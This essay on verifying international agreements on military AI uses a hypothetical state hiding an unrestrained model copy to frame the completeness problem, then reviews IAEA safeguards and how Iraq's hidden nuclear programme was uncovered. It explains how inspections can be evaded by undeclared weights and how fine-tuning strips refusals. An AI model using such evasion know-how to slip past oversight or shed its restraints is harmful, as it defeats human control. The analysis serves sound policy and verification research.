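# Undeclared parallel AI systems and the completeness problem in inspections

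## The problem of the model that inspectors are not shown

An undeclared parallel system is an AI system that a state keeps out of its declaration while it shows inspectors other systems. The declaration is the state's formal statement of what it has, where everything is and what it is used for. Undeclared systems are a problem for any agreement that limits what AI may do and relies on inspections to check the limits, because inspectors can confirm that every entry in a declaration is true and still not know whether anything is missing. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s. They distinguish the correctness of a declaration, meaning that every entry is true, from its completeness, meaning that it leaves out nothing it should contain.

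Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that the AI systems in their armed forces will refuse to start an attack. State A declares forty systems at twelve sites. Inspectors from B visit all twelve, put each system through several thousand simulated crises in which someone orders a first strike, and record a refusal every time. State A has told the truth about all forty systems, but it also keeps a disk in an undeclared building. The disk holds a copy of the same model, saved before engineers trained it to refuse.

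The inspectors know that forty systems, on the days of the visits, refused the orders the inspectors thought to give. An operator could still change the software the following week, or an untested wording could get a system to comply. Looking inside the model cannot settle the matter either. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, judged the available techniques inadequate for reliably proving a model's inner workings to another party. Still, these are gaps in knowledge about the forty systems, and more visits and better tests would narrow them.

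The inspectors have learned nothing about the disk. The forty declared systems would have passed whether or not it existed, so the inspectors cannot use those results to tell an honest state from a cheating one. B would learn no more about the disk by testing four hundred declared systems.

### Weights, chips and inspections

A disk is enough to hold a trained model because the model is essentially a file of numbers, the weights, which determine its output for any input. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and a drive of that size fits in a pocket.

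Training sets a model's weights. Thousands of chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as they go. Running the finished model is called inference, during which chips load the weights and calculate a response. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, which changes how a finished model behaves. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who holds the weights can use it to remove those refusals. An unconstrained model, one without the restraints the agreement requires, therefore need not come from a secret laboratory. In the example, state A had an unconstrained model before it had a compliant one.

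Compute means the chips and processing time that training or inference needs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second at the precision common in training, and a chip twice as fast counts as two. If chips achieve 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 290 days on 10,000 H100-equivalents and about 29 days on 100,000.

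Inference for a single copy takes far less hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold a one-terabyte model. The usual server has eight, so in practice it would take sixteen, or two servers in a rack. A state that wanted to run a thousand copies at once would need 16,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

Most proposals for checking AI start with compute because of this physical footprint. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that developing AI at scale needs large clusters of hardware, that people can count and restrict hardware, and that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, because anyone can copy and share them. The same is true of weights, although producing them takes a great deal of compute.

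Inspections are one part of verification, which Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* defines as the process of confirming whether actors comply with agreed rules. In an inspection, outsiders examine a place, a machine or a record and compare what they find with the declaration. For military AI, the two sides would first have to agree on what inspectors may see. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists weights, code, training data and logs as the material to negotiate over, with privacy protections so that no country has to hand over everything. Such access helps inspectors check the systems they have been told about.

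### Safeguards and arms control

People who look to nuclear history for help with AI tend to treat two different practices as one. Panda and McKeon (2026), who have long experience of nuclear weapons policy, make this complaint in *Trust, but P(verify)*, and their distinction is useful for the case of the hidden disk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out safeguards. Panda and McKeon call them *intra*-state verification because they aim to establish that a country's civilian nuclear energy programme really is civilian. The agency's core task is to detect in good time if a state diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. A state is in noncompliance if it refuses safeguards or if inspectors catch it breaking them.

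In arms control, rival states agree on a protocol, ideally in a binding treaty, and each then judges whether the other's observed behaviour complies with it. Arms control has no standard form. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union posted inspectors at the gates of each other's missile plants, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a network of remote sensors for monitoring.

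Politically, the case of states A and B is one of arms control. Most states under IAEA safeguards have given up nuclear weapons, whereas A and B both keep military AI and accept a restraint on it. Each also has to let a rival near some of its most sensitive systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as the location or capacity of computers, can reveal strategic information. The two sides also have no agency that both already trust to inspect on their behalf.

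The inspectors' job looks more like nuclear safeguards than like arms control between the superpowers. AI is largely a civilian technology, and the same chips, often the same models, can serve a bank and a general staff. The feared violation is a small diversion from a large, legitimate programme, and inspectors have to search a whole country for it. Superpower arms control mostly dealt with large objects such as missiles and launchers, and a few hidden extras added little to an arsenal of thousands, whereas a single unconstrained copy of an AI model could be the entire violation.

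Neither practice offers much guidance on inspecting AI models, because both deal with physical things such as kilograms of uranium, missiles and underground explosions. An inspector at a factory gate could X-ray a container to see whether anything inside was long enough to be a banned missile. A restraint, however, is a tendency in how a model responds, and the restrained and unrestrained versions can be files of the same length that run on the same chips. Model files can also be duplicated in an afternoon, unlike uranium or missiles, and this matters a great deal for any system of accounts.

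Panda and McKeon caution against relying on engineering alone to solve this problem. Technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but they think the main obstacles have been political, both domestic and international, and they expect the same for AI.

### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement between states on AI yet provides for inspections. The closest real counterpart to the example dates from 19 November 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. In the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), Bessent mentions other protections but describes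 none. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Such a rule would in one respect be harder to check than the refusals in the example, because human involvement is a property of the chain of command rather than the model. The same model can run with an officer approving each step or with nobody approving anything, so testing it gives inspectors little evidence of which arrangement a state would use in a war.

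The Shenzhen understanding had a narrower forerunner in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, suggested building on that agreement with an official dialogue on military AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up regular AI talks with a looser brief, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describe the purpose of the talks in nearly the same words, as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Wu (2026) judged in an Associated Press report, *China and the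 US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) reports that Bessent said in November the incident channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious trouble. That could be valuable in a crisis, but each government decides what to report through the channel, and a government that is hiding a model will not report it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

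Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November 2026, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other scholars. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) propose turning broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another country can check, and they discuss oversight, proofs and infrastructure as three complementary ways of checking them. They also want research on the tools to proceed in a way both countries can trust. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that workable arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities on both sides.

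The claim "Our military AI will never start a war" is too vague for anyone to inspect. Inspectors can test the claim "Every system at these twelve sites runs this file, and the file refuses in these five thousand scenarios." The trouble with the disk lies in a third claim, "There is no other file," which is just as concrete but which inspectors have no particular place to test.

Other proposals come from the campaign to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The statement does not use the word "verification", but Fortune (2026) immediately connected it with the need to confirm that a slowdown is happening, and with talk of a deal modelled on nuclear arms control. In September,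 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,SAID in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capability gains should slow so that work on the risks could keep up. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published the same month, named verification as the major obstacle, because a country that cannot check on the others has reason to assume the worst and cheat in turn.

The Lowy article uses the example of a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a new model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) develops a similar idea into a full proposal, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of operations in a training run and verify compliance by tracking AI chips.

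Such a cap would help states A and B less than it might seem, because it limits the size of training runs and A has already finished its run. Copying the finished file takes almost no compute, and fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals takes little, so A could stay under any plausible cap and still keep the disk in its drawer. Tracking chips is more relevant because a model needs hardware to run, but two servers would be hard to find in a large country.

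The equipment for this is not ready either. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report and one of the more hopeful assessments, finds that many kinds of AI agreement are verifiable in principle and that checking AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for checks carried out by the chips themselves ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

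### The question

A hidden model threatens the other side only if it is capable enough to matter in a war and its owner has, or can quickly get, the chips to run it at the scale the task demands. An obsolete model on a forgotten drive would breach the agreement without changing anybody's military prospects. No inspectorate can prove that a file exists nowhere in a country, but a government deciding whether to stay in an agreement does not need such proof, only good enough grounds for continuing its own restraint. The question is therefore what evidence would justify confidence that no unconstrained model of military importance exists outside the declaration.

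## Correct and complete declarations in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this question since 1991, when they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while passing inspections at its declared sites. Until then, the IAEA had mostly checked what states declared. It spent much of the 1990s working out how to look for what they had left out.

### Two ways a declaration can fail

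A declaration can have only true entries and still be incomplete, or list everything and still contain an error. Suppose a state has three stores of plutonium, which hold 10, 20 and 30 kilograms. If it accurately declares only the two smaller stores, the declaration is correct but incomplete. If it lists all three but puts the largest at 35 kilograms, the declaration is complete but incorrect. An inspector who accurately weighs the declared plutonium would find the false figure but not the missing store.

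Correctness and completeness overlap when a state understates an entry. If the largest store holds 30 kilograms and the state declares 25, the entry is false and the declaration also omits 5 kilograms. Inspectors can still treat this as a question of correctness, because the state has told them which building to visit.

Correctness and completeness are synonymous for a state that declares it has almost no nuclear material, as Richard Hooper, who managed the IAEA's main reform of safeguards in the 1990s, pointed out in *The Changing Nature of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2003). Such a state's declaration is a single entry, "We have no significant nuclear material," which is true only if the state has left nothing out. In 2003 about 120 states had, or expected to have, a "small quantities protocol" that suspended most inspection procedures because of this claim. The original version excused them even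 from filing an initial inventory. The agency came to regard that as a weakness and no longer draws any conclusion about states that still use the old text.

The agreement determines what a state must declare. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines undeclared material as material that a state is required to declare but has not. A state with only the basic agreement does not have to declare a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, because the workshop holds no nuclear material. Under the Additional Protocol of 1997, the state must declare the workshop, and omitting it is a breach.

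### Auditing the material

Inspectors check correctness through nuclear material accountancy. In the *IAEA Bulletin* (1999), Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of the agency's safeguards department, compared it to financial accounting. Each plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material, the state reports the figures to the agency, and inspectors compare them with the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.

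The unit of account is the material balance area, a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take stock of what is inside. Roughly once a year the operator takes stock, and inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that turns plutonium into reactor fuel might start the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receive 1,000 and ship 900, which should leave 400. If the operator measures 398, the material unaccounted for is 2 kilograms.

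Plutonium can seem to be missing from a plant even if nobody has taken any, because some sticks to the inside of equipment and every measurement has some error. Suppose the errors combine to a standard deviation of 3 kilograms and follow a normal distribution. A plant from which nothing was taken would then show a gap of 2 kilograms or more between its recorded and measured plutonium about one year in four. If inspectors raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 4.9 kilograms, they will wrongly suspect such a plant one year in twenty, and they will catch the removal of 8 kilograms about 85% of the time.

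Missing plutonium is harder to detect at larger plants. If the plant handles eight times as much plutonium and the measurement errors grow in proportion, the standard deviation is 24 kilograms. To keep false alarms at one in twenty, inspectors have to ignore any gap below about 39 kilograms, and their chance of detecting the removal of 8 kilograms drops to around one in ten.

The IAEA backs up nuclear material accounts with seals and cameras. A broken seal is a sign that someone may have opened a container since the last inspection, and inspectors can check camera footage for unreported movements. If the seals and footage are in order, inspectors do not have to measure everything again. In 2025 the agency checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).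 It also carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field.

Inspectors also have to allow for falsified records. In the example, the operator could remove 8 kilograms, leaving 390, and record shipments of 908 instead of 900. The sum becomes 300 + 1,000 − 908 − 390, which is still 2. To catch this, inspectors have to measure the shipments themselves or compare the records with those of the receiving plant. The agency's glossary lists other methods of concealment, including borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

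All these tricks start with declared material. Plutonium from an undeclared reactor appears in none of the four terms of the equation, so the accounts of every declared plant can balance while that reactor runs.

Good accounts of nuclear material make a hidden programme harder to run. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium, and if the state takes it from declared stocks, inspectors may notice the shortfall. To avoid that risk, the state has to get uranium elsewhere, perhaps from a secret mine, and hide each step of the processing. Similar accounts would not hinder a state that wanted a second copy of an AI model, because copying the weights from a declared server leaves the original in place.

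### How much material, and how soon

No accounting system can trace every gram, so the IAEA bases its goals on how much material is needed to make a bomb. This amount, called a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). The figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction.

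The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, assuming it has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency's timeliness goals determine how often inspectors check that no large amount of material has suddenly disappeared. Traditionally, the agency based these goals on the conversion times because, as Hooper explained, inspectors had little assurance that a state did not already have a secret conversion plant ready for the material.

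The last column of the table gives the goals Hooper described for integrated safeguards, a lighter regime for states whose declarations the agency has judged complete as well as correct.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Traditional timeliness goal | Goal under integrated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, unused, as a compound | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 1 month |
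| Plutonium in fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 3 months |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months | 1 year |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year | 1 year |

If inspectors have good grounds to believe that no hidden reprocessing plant exists, they can check spent fuel less often, because anyone who stole it would first have to build a plant. But if they are wrong, they will check the fuel too seldom.

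Iran shows how quickly even the audit can break down. In a statement to the IAEA's Board, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, put the country's stockpile of highly enriched uranium at over 400 kilograms. At 60% enrichment, that would contain about 240 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities. The agency reported in its paper on Iran for the Board that verification of this uranium was overdue by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). The Australian mission to the United Nations in Vienna noted in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that the agency could draw no conclusion about the stockpile for 2025 as a whole. The problem was one of correctness, because Iran had declared the uranium but the agency could not go and check that it was there.

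### How completeness became the agency's business

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a "comprehensive safeguards agreement" with the IAEA. These agreements are based on INFCIRC/153, a model text that the agency's Board of Governors approved in April 1971. Paragraph 2 of the model gives the agency the right and obligation to ensure that safeguards apply "on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" in the state. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The paragraph does not limit this duty to material that the state has declared.

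For two decades, inspectors tacitly assumed that a new state's first inventory was complete. They verified its figures and then set up accounts at one location after another. Their limited rights of access reinforced this approach. On routine inspections they could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants, where they needed to measure material. As Goldschmidt acknowledged, this gave them little chance of detecting an activity that used no safeguarded material.

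The agency had one stronger power, which it seldom used. It could ask for a special inspection if it believed a state was withholding information.

In 1991, the Board told the agency for the first time to verify the completeness of an initial report. The report came from South Africa, which had built nuclear weapons and then given them up. Inspectors went through the plants' operating histories, compared the declared amounts with everything else they knew, and pursued the discrepancies. Hooper describes the process as long and difficult but successful, and he gives much of the credit to the South African authorities. Inspectors may need access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to show them, and South Africa gave them that access. North Korea also cooperated at first, but this broke down once inspectors found problems.

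In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, so named because it was supposed to produce proposals within two years. Its staff sorted the proposals into two parts. Part I contained measures the agency believed it could take under existing agreements, such as collecting environmental samples at places inspectors already visited and making more use of unannounced inspections. Part II contained measures for which states would have to grant new legal rights.

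In March 1995 the Board endorsed the programme's general direction and took the position that safeguards under comprehensive agreements should be designed to verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, and so give credible assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Part II became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997. Each state decides whether to sign one.

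### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than the basic agreement requires. The basic agreement applies its full accounting procedures only once uranium is pure enough to make fuel or to enrich. The Protocol extends reporting to uranium mines and nuclear waste. The state also has to describe every building on its nuclear sites, its fuel-cycle research even when no nuclear material is involved, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment.

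The longer list gives inspectors more facts to compare. Goldschmidt explains that a nuclear programme is a set of connected activities, each of which needs certain equipment, uses a predictable amount of material and leaves traces. Suppose a state reports mining 50 tonnes of uranium a year, while its reactors use 40 and it neither exports nor stores the rest. Ten tonnes of natural uranium contain one significant quantity, so inspectors can ask where the other ten tonnes went, although an accountant at a declared plant would have found nothing wrong.

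Inspectors can follow up questions about a state's declaration through complementary access, which means visits beyond the strategic points of the basic agreement. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a nuclear site for another inspection, they can ask to see any other building there on two hours' notice. They may use this access to look for undeclared material at a site, confirm that an old plant has closed for good, or resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete.

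The Protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. It forbids the agency from checking the new declarations mechanically or systematically, and a state can shield commercial secrets and other sensitive information during a visit. Inspectors may ask to take environmental samples at a location the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, such as samples from nearby.

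Environmental sampling usually means wiping surfaces with a cloth and sending it to a laboratory. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium shed microscopic particles, and the mix of isotopes in a particle can reveal whether someone has enriched the uranium and how far. In Iran, the IAEA used complementary access at three undeclared locations. The agency reports in its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) that Iran gave it information in 2023 about man-made uranium particles at one of them. The agency stood by its view that undeclared nuclear work had taken place there.

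To bring all this together, the agency began writing a report on each state as a whole. Analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers, trade journals and information from other governments. They also work out acquisition paths, the sequences of steps by which the state could obtain one significant quantity of material fit for a bomb. One path might start with the diversion of declared spent fuel, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant, and end with conversion to metal at a hidden site. Analysts consider what is technically possible, regardless of the government's intentions.

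Hooper called the change in the department's culture a revolution. Until these reports, he wrote, the department had never systematically documented the basis for its conclusions. But the agency's budget had not grown in real terms for fifteen years, and he thought savings from lighter inspections would not cover the cost of the new work.

### The broader conclusion

Each year the agency states what it has concluded about every state under safeguards. The strongest statement it makes is the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It reserves this for states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force. Before drawing it, the agency has to find:

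- no indication that anyone diverted declared material;
- no indication of undeclared production or processing at declared plants;
- no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

For other states with comprehensive agreements, the usual conclusion is that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The word "declared" replaces "all" because this conclusion covers whether a state's declaration is correct, not whether it is complete.

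The agency writes "no indication" because its inspectors cannot observe the absence of a violation. It says in the glossary that it cannot provide absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance instead. Concluding from "we found no indication" that "all material remained in peaceful activities" is therefore a judgement, and its strength depends on how likely the agency would have been to notice a violation.

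The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2006* reported the conclusion for 32 of the 75 states with both agreements in force. By 2023 the figure was 74 of 136. The agency's summary for 2024 lists 75 of 137, including Morocco for the first time. The figure for 2025 was again 75, and the agency had not finished evaluating another 63 states with a Protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

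Progress since 2023 has thus been slow. For most of the 63 states, inclusion means that the agency has not completed its evaluation, and it is not an accusation against any of them. In Ukraine, conditions outside the government's control have kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. This prevents the agency from drawing the broader conclusion, even though it has found nothing to suggest a weapons programme.

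Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can inspect that state's declared plants less often under integrated safeguards. In 2023 it did so in 70 states for at least part of the year. The prospect of fewer inspections helps to explain why many governments were willing to sign agreements that required more openness about the whole country.

None of this applies to the states most likely to matter in an agreement on military AI. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France may keep nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they accept safeguards voluntarily. Each offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. For 2023, the agency's conclusion about these five countries covered only the material under safeguards in the selected facilities. It has never drawn a broader conclusion for the United States or China,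 so it has never certified a superpower's declaration as complete.

### The dispute over the mandate

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA may verify that a state's declaration is complete if the state has not accepted an Additional Protocol. More than forty states with comprehensive agreements had not accepted one at the end of 2024. The agency maintains in its annual statements that a comprehensive agreement gives it the authority to verify completeness but only limited tools for doing so.

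Those who hold that the agency's duty extends to undeclared material start from the word "all" in paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153. They argue that if the duty covered only declared material, a state could keep a tonne of plutonium out of safeguards by not declaring it, which would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They add that the power to hold special inspections would make little sense if inspectors had to accept every declaration as complete. They also cite the Board's decisions between 1991 and 1995 as evidence of how member states understood the agreements.

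Critics, including the Iranian government and some international lawyers, read the same paragraph differently. It requires the agency to apply safeguards "in accordance with the terms of the agreement", which describe accounts, declared plants and strategic points. The stated purpose is to verify that material is not diverted to weapons, which is a narrower task than certifying that a country contains nothing undeclared. Critics also ask why anyone needed a Protocol if the agency already had the authority. States are free to refuse the Protocol, but critics say the agency in effect makes it compulsory by reading the same duties into the older agreement. They add that a Board vote cannot rewrite a treaty without the state's consent.

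Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) observe that some safeguards terms have more than one meaning, depending on the type of agreement and on how the agency applies it. They discuss "undeclared nuclear material", "diversion" and "non-compliance" among the most important terms. The agency's glossary cannot settle which meaning applies, because it carries a notice that it has no legal status.

A related dispute began in the early 2010s over the "State-level concept", the agency's name for planning inspections around a country as a whole instead of applying the same criteria to every plant of a given type. Russia and several other governments worried that this would give the agency's officials too much freedom to treat some countries more harshly than others. In a supplementary paper (IAEA, 2014), the agency replied that the concept would create no new rights or obligations, that its procedures would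 be uniform and non-discriminatory, and that accountancy would remain at the core of safeguards.

The agency has the better argument about the scope of its mandate. The text covers all material in peaceful activities, and a duty that covered only what a state chose to declare would be nearly worthless. The critics have a stronger case about access, because a right to verify material does not by itself give inspectors the right to enter a particular location. The division of Programme 93+2 into two parts fits this reading, since the agency asked its members for new legal authority only where it needed new powers.

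In practice the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. In a state without a Protocol, the agency still studies satellite images and published information, and it would report any sign of undeclared activity. It also concedes, in the statement for 2023, that it cannot give credible assurance that such a state has no undeclared material or activities. The unresolved question is whether the state must answer the agency's questions about a building that appears in no declaration. Negotiators of an AI agreement could settle that in advance by putting the duty to declare everything and the right to look for omissions in the same treaty, so that no state could accept one without the other.

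## How hidden nuclear programmes came to light in Iraq and North Korea

Iraq and North Korea forced the IAEA to take completeness seriously. Iraq's secret programme came to light only after a war. In North Korea, inspectors had reason to doubt the first declaration within about two months of starting work. The hidden work was easier to detect there because North Korea had done it in the same rooms as its declared work, and some of the residue was still inside the equipment.

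### What inspectors saw at Tuwaitha

Iraq declared two research reactors, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a store at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited them twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, wrote that the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information and no routine right to inspect the rest of Tuwaitha.

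*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) quotes the agency's statement for 1986, which reported that inspectors had detected no anomaly that would indicate the diversion of a significant amount of safeguarded material in any state under safeguards. As far as anyone knows, this was true of Iraq, but the statement did not cover material that Iraq had never placed under safeguards.

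By then Iraq had been working on enrichment for four years. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who appears to have led the nuclear programme, later told inspectors that the government had switched from reactors to enrichment in response to Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, estimated that the effort had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and cost perhaps $5–10 billion.

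Iraq tried several enrichment methods but relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in its wartime bomb project and then abandoned. A separator gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them in a beam and sends them through a strong magnetic field, which bends their path. Uranium-238 is about 1.3% heavier than uranium-235, so its path bends slightly less. In Iraq's larger machines, where the beam curved with a radius of one metre, the two isotopes ended up about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, far enough to be collected in separate pockets. Each machine produces very little, so a bomb programme needs dozens of them, magnets that weigh tens of tonnes and a great deal of electricity.

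The main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had room for 70 separators. At full performance it could have made 15–30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the war began, only eight separators were running. Iraq later declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 4%, which contains about 24 grams of uranium-235, or a thousandth of a significant quantity. Davis and Kay could not say whether Iraq would have got all 70 machines working, but they judged that it was only 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

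None of this showed up in the accounts at Tuwaitha, because the uranium came from elsewhere. Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, or about forty significant quantities. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and recovered some as a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. The equipment also attracted little attention, because most of the parts were ordinary laboratory goods that no government controlled, and Iraq ordered the iron cores for the magnets from Europe in rough form and finished them at home.

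John Carlson explains in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center that the IAEA had assumed any secret programme would have links to the declared one, where ordinary inspections would detect it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists other explanations for this gap in the original agreements. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and they thought a self-contained fuel cycle was beyond most states. In Iraq, the intelligence agencies and most independent experts overlooked electromagnetic separation. The IAEA would not have welcomed a tip anyway, because its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

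Iraq used declared equipment for a small part of its secret work. It made about 6 grams of plutonium in violation of its obligations, half of it from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The other half came from a model fuel bundle, meant only for display, which Iraq filled with uranium and used in a reactor that inspectors regularly visited. This was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, far too little for the agency to detect through its material accounting.

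### War, photographs and a defector

Iraq's hidden nuclear programme began to come to light by accident during the Gulf War of early 1991. A US aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya, which analysts had marked as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hauling equipment out of the building. The Americans concluded that the site was important and destroyed it, along with an identical plant at Ash Sharqat in the north, but they still did not know what Iraq had been doing there.

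In April the UN Security Council demanded a full declaration as a condition of the ceasefire. On 18 April Iraq denied having any nuclear material usable in weapons, but on 27 April it admitted to some material and facilities unknown to the IAEA. When the first inspectors arrived in May, Iraqi staff readily showed them the declared reactor fuel, which they had moved to pits on a farm at the height of the bombing. An inspector recalled in an oral history for PNNL, an American national laboratory, that satellites had missed the move completely.

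At Tarmiya the team found buildings stripped of equipment. Iraq said the site had made transformers, but the power supply was far too large for that. More than a hundred one-megawatt transformers fed a single hall, and the site had its own 175-megawatt substation. Veterans of the American wartime programme examined the team's photographs and helped work out what the buildings were for.

Two more pieces of evidence emerged within weeks. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha and taking them away as soon as the team left Iraq. A defector who had fled during the team's visit claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project. The discs turned out to be parts of the project's magnets.

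Dust from the sites was also evidence of electromagnetic separation. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, and every enrichment plant leaves behind depleted uranium that contains less. Centrifuge plants usually stop at 0.2 or 0.3%, because extracting the rest costs more than it is worth. An electromagnetic separator collects the two isotopes in different pockets, so the uranium-238 can be almost free of uranium-235. Inspectors' samples contained uranium so depleted that only this method could have produced it, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002).

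### The confrontations of 1991

Iraq still had not admitted to the programme, so the second team looked for the magnets. On 23 June the inspectors reached a military site at Abu Ghraib, where they photographed crates through the fence and heard heavy equipment starting up inside. Iraqi officials kept them out for three days, and by then the site was empty.

On 28 June the team arrived unannounced at a military transport base near Fallujah. Guards refused them entry but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed it. The drivers had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was uncovered. Iraqi security men shot at the photographers and searched them, but the photographers kept the film. When the inspectors asked to see the convoy,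 Iraq assembled a different one and gave them two days to examine it. It carried none of the equipment in the pictures.

Iraq declared its enrichment work on 7 July 1991, three months after the Security Council's demand and nine years after the work began, but continued to deny that it had tried to design a weapon. In late September, a team searching offices in Baghdad found staff and purchasing records, as well as calculations for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of nuclear material. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a car park from 24 to 28 September to try to get the papers back, and during that time the inspectors read some of them to headquarters over the telephone. The inspectors also learned from the papers the purpose of Al Atheer, a laboratory complex that inspectors had visited that summer and found suspicious but could not identify as part of a weapons programme.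 In October, Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on nuclear weapons.

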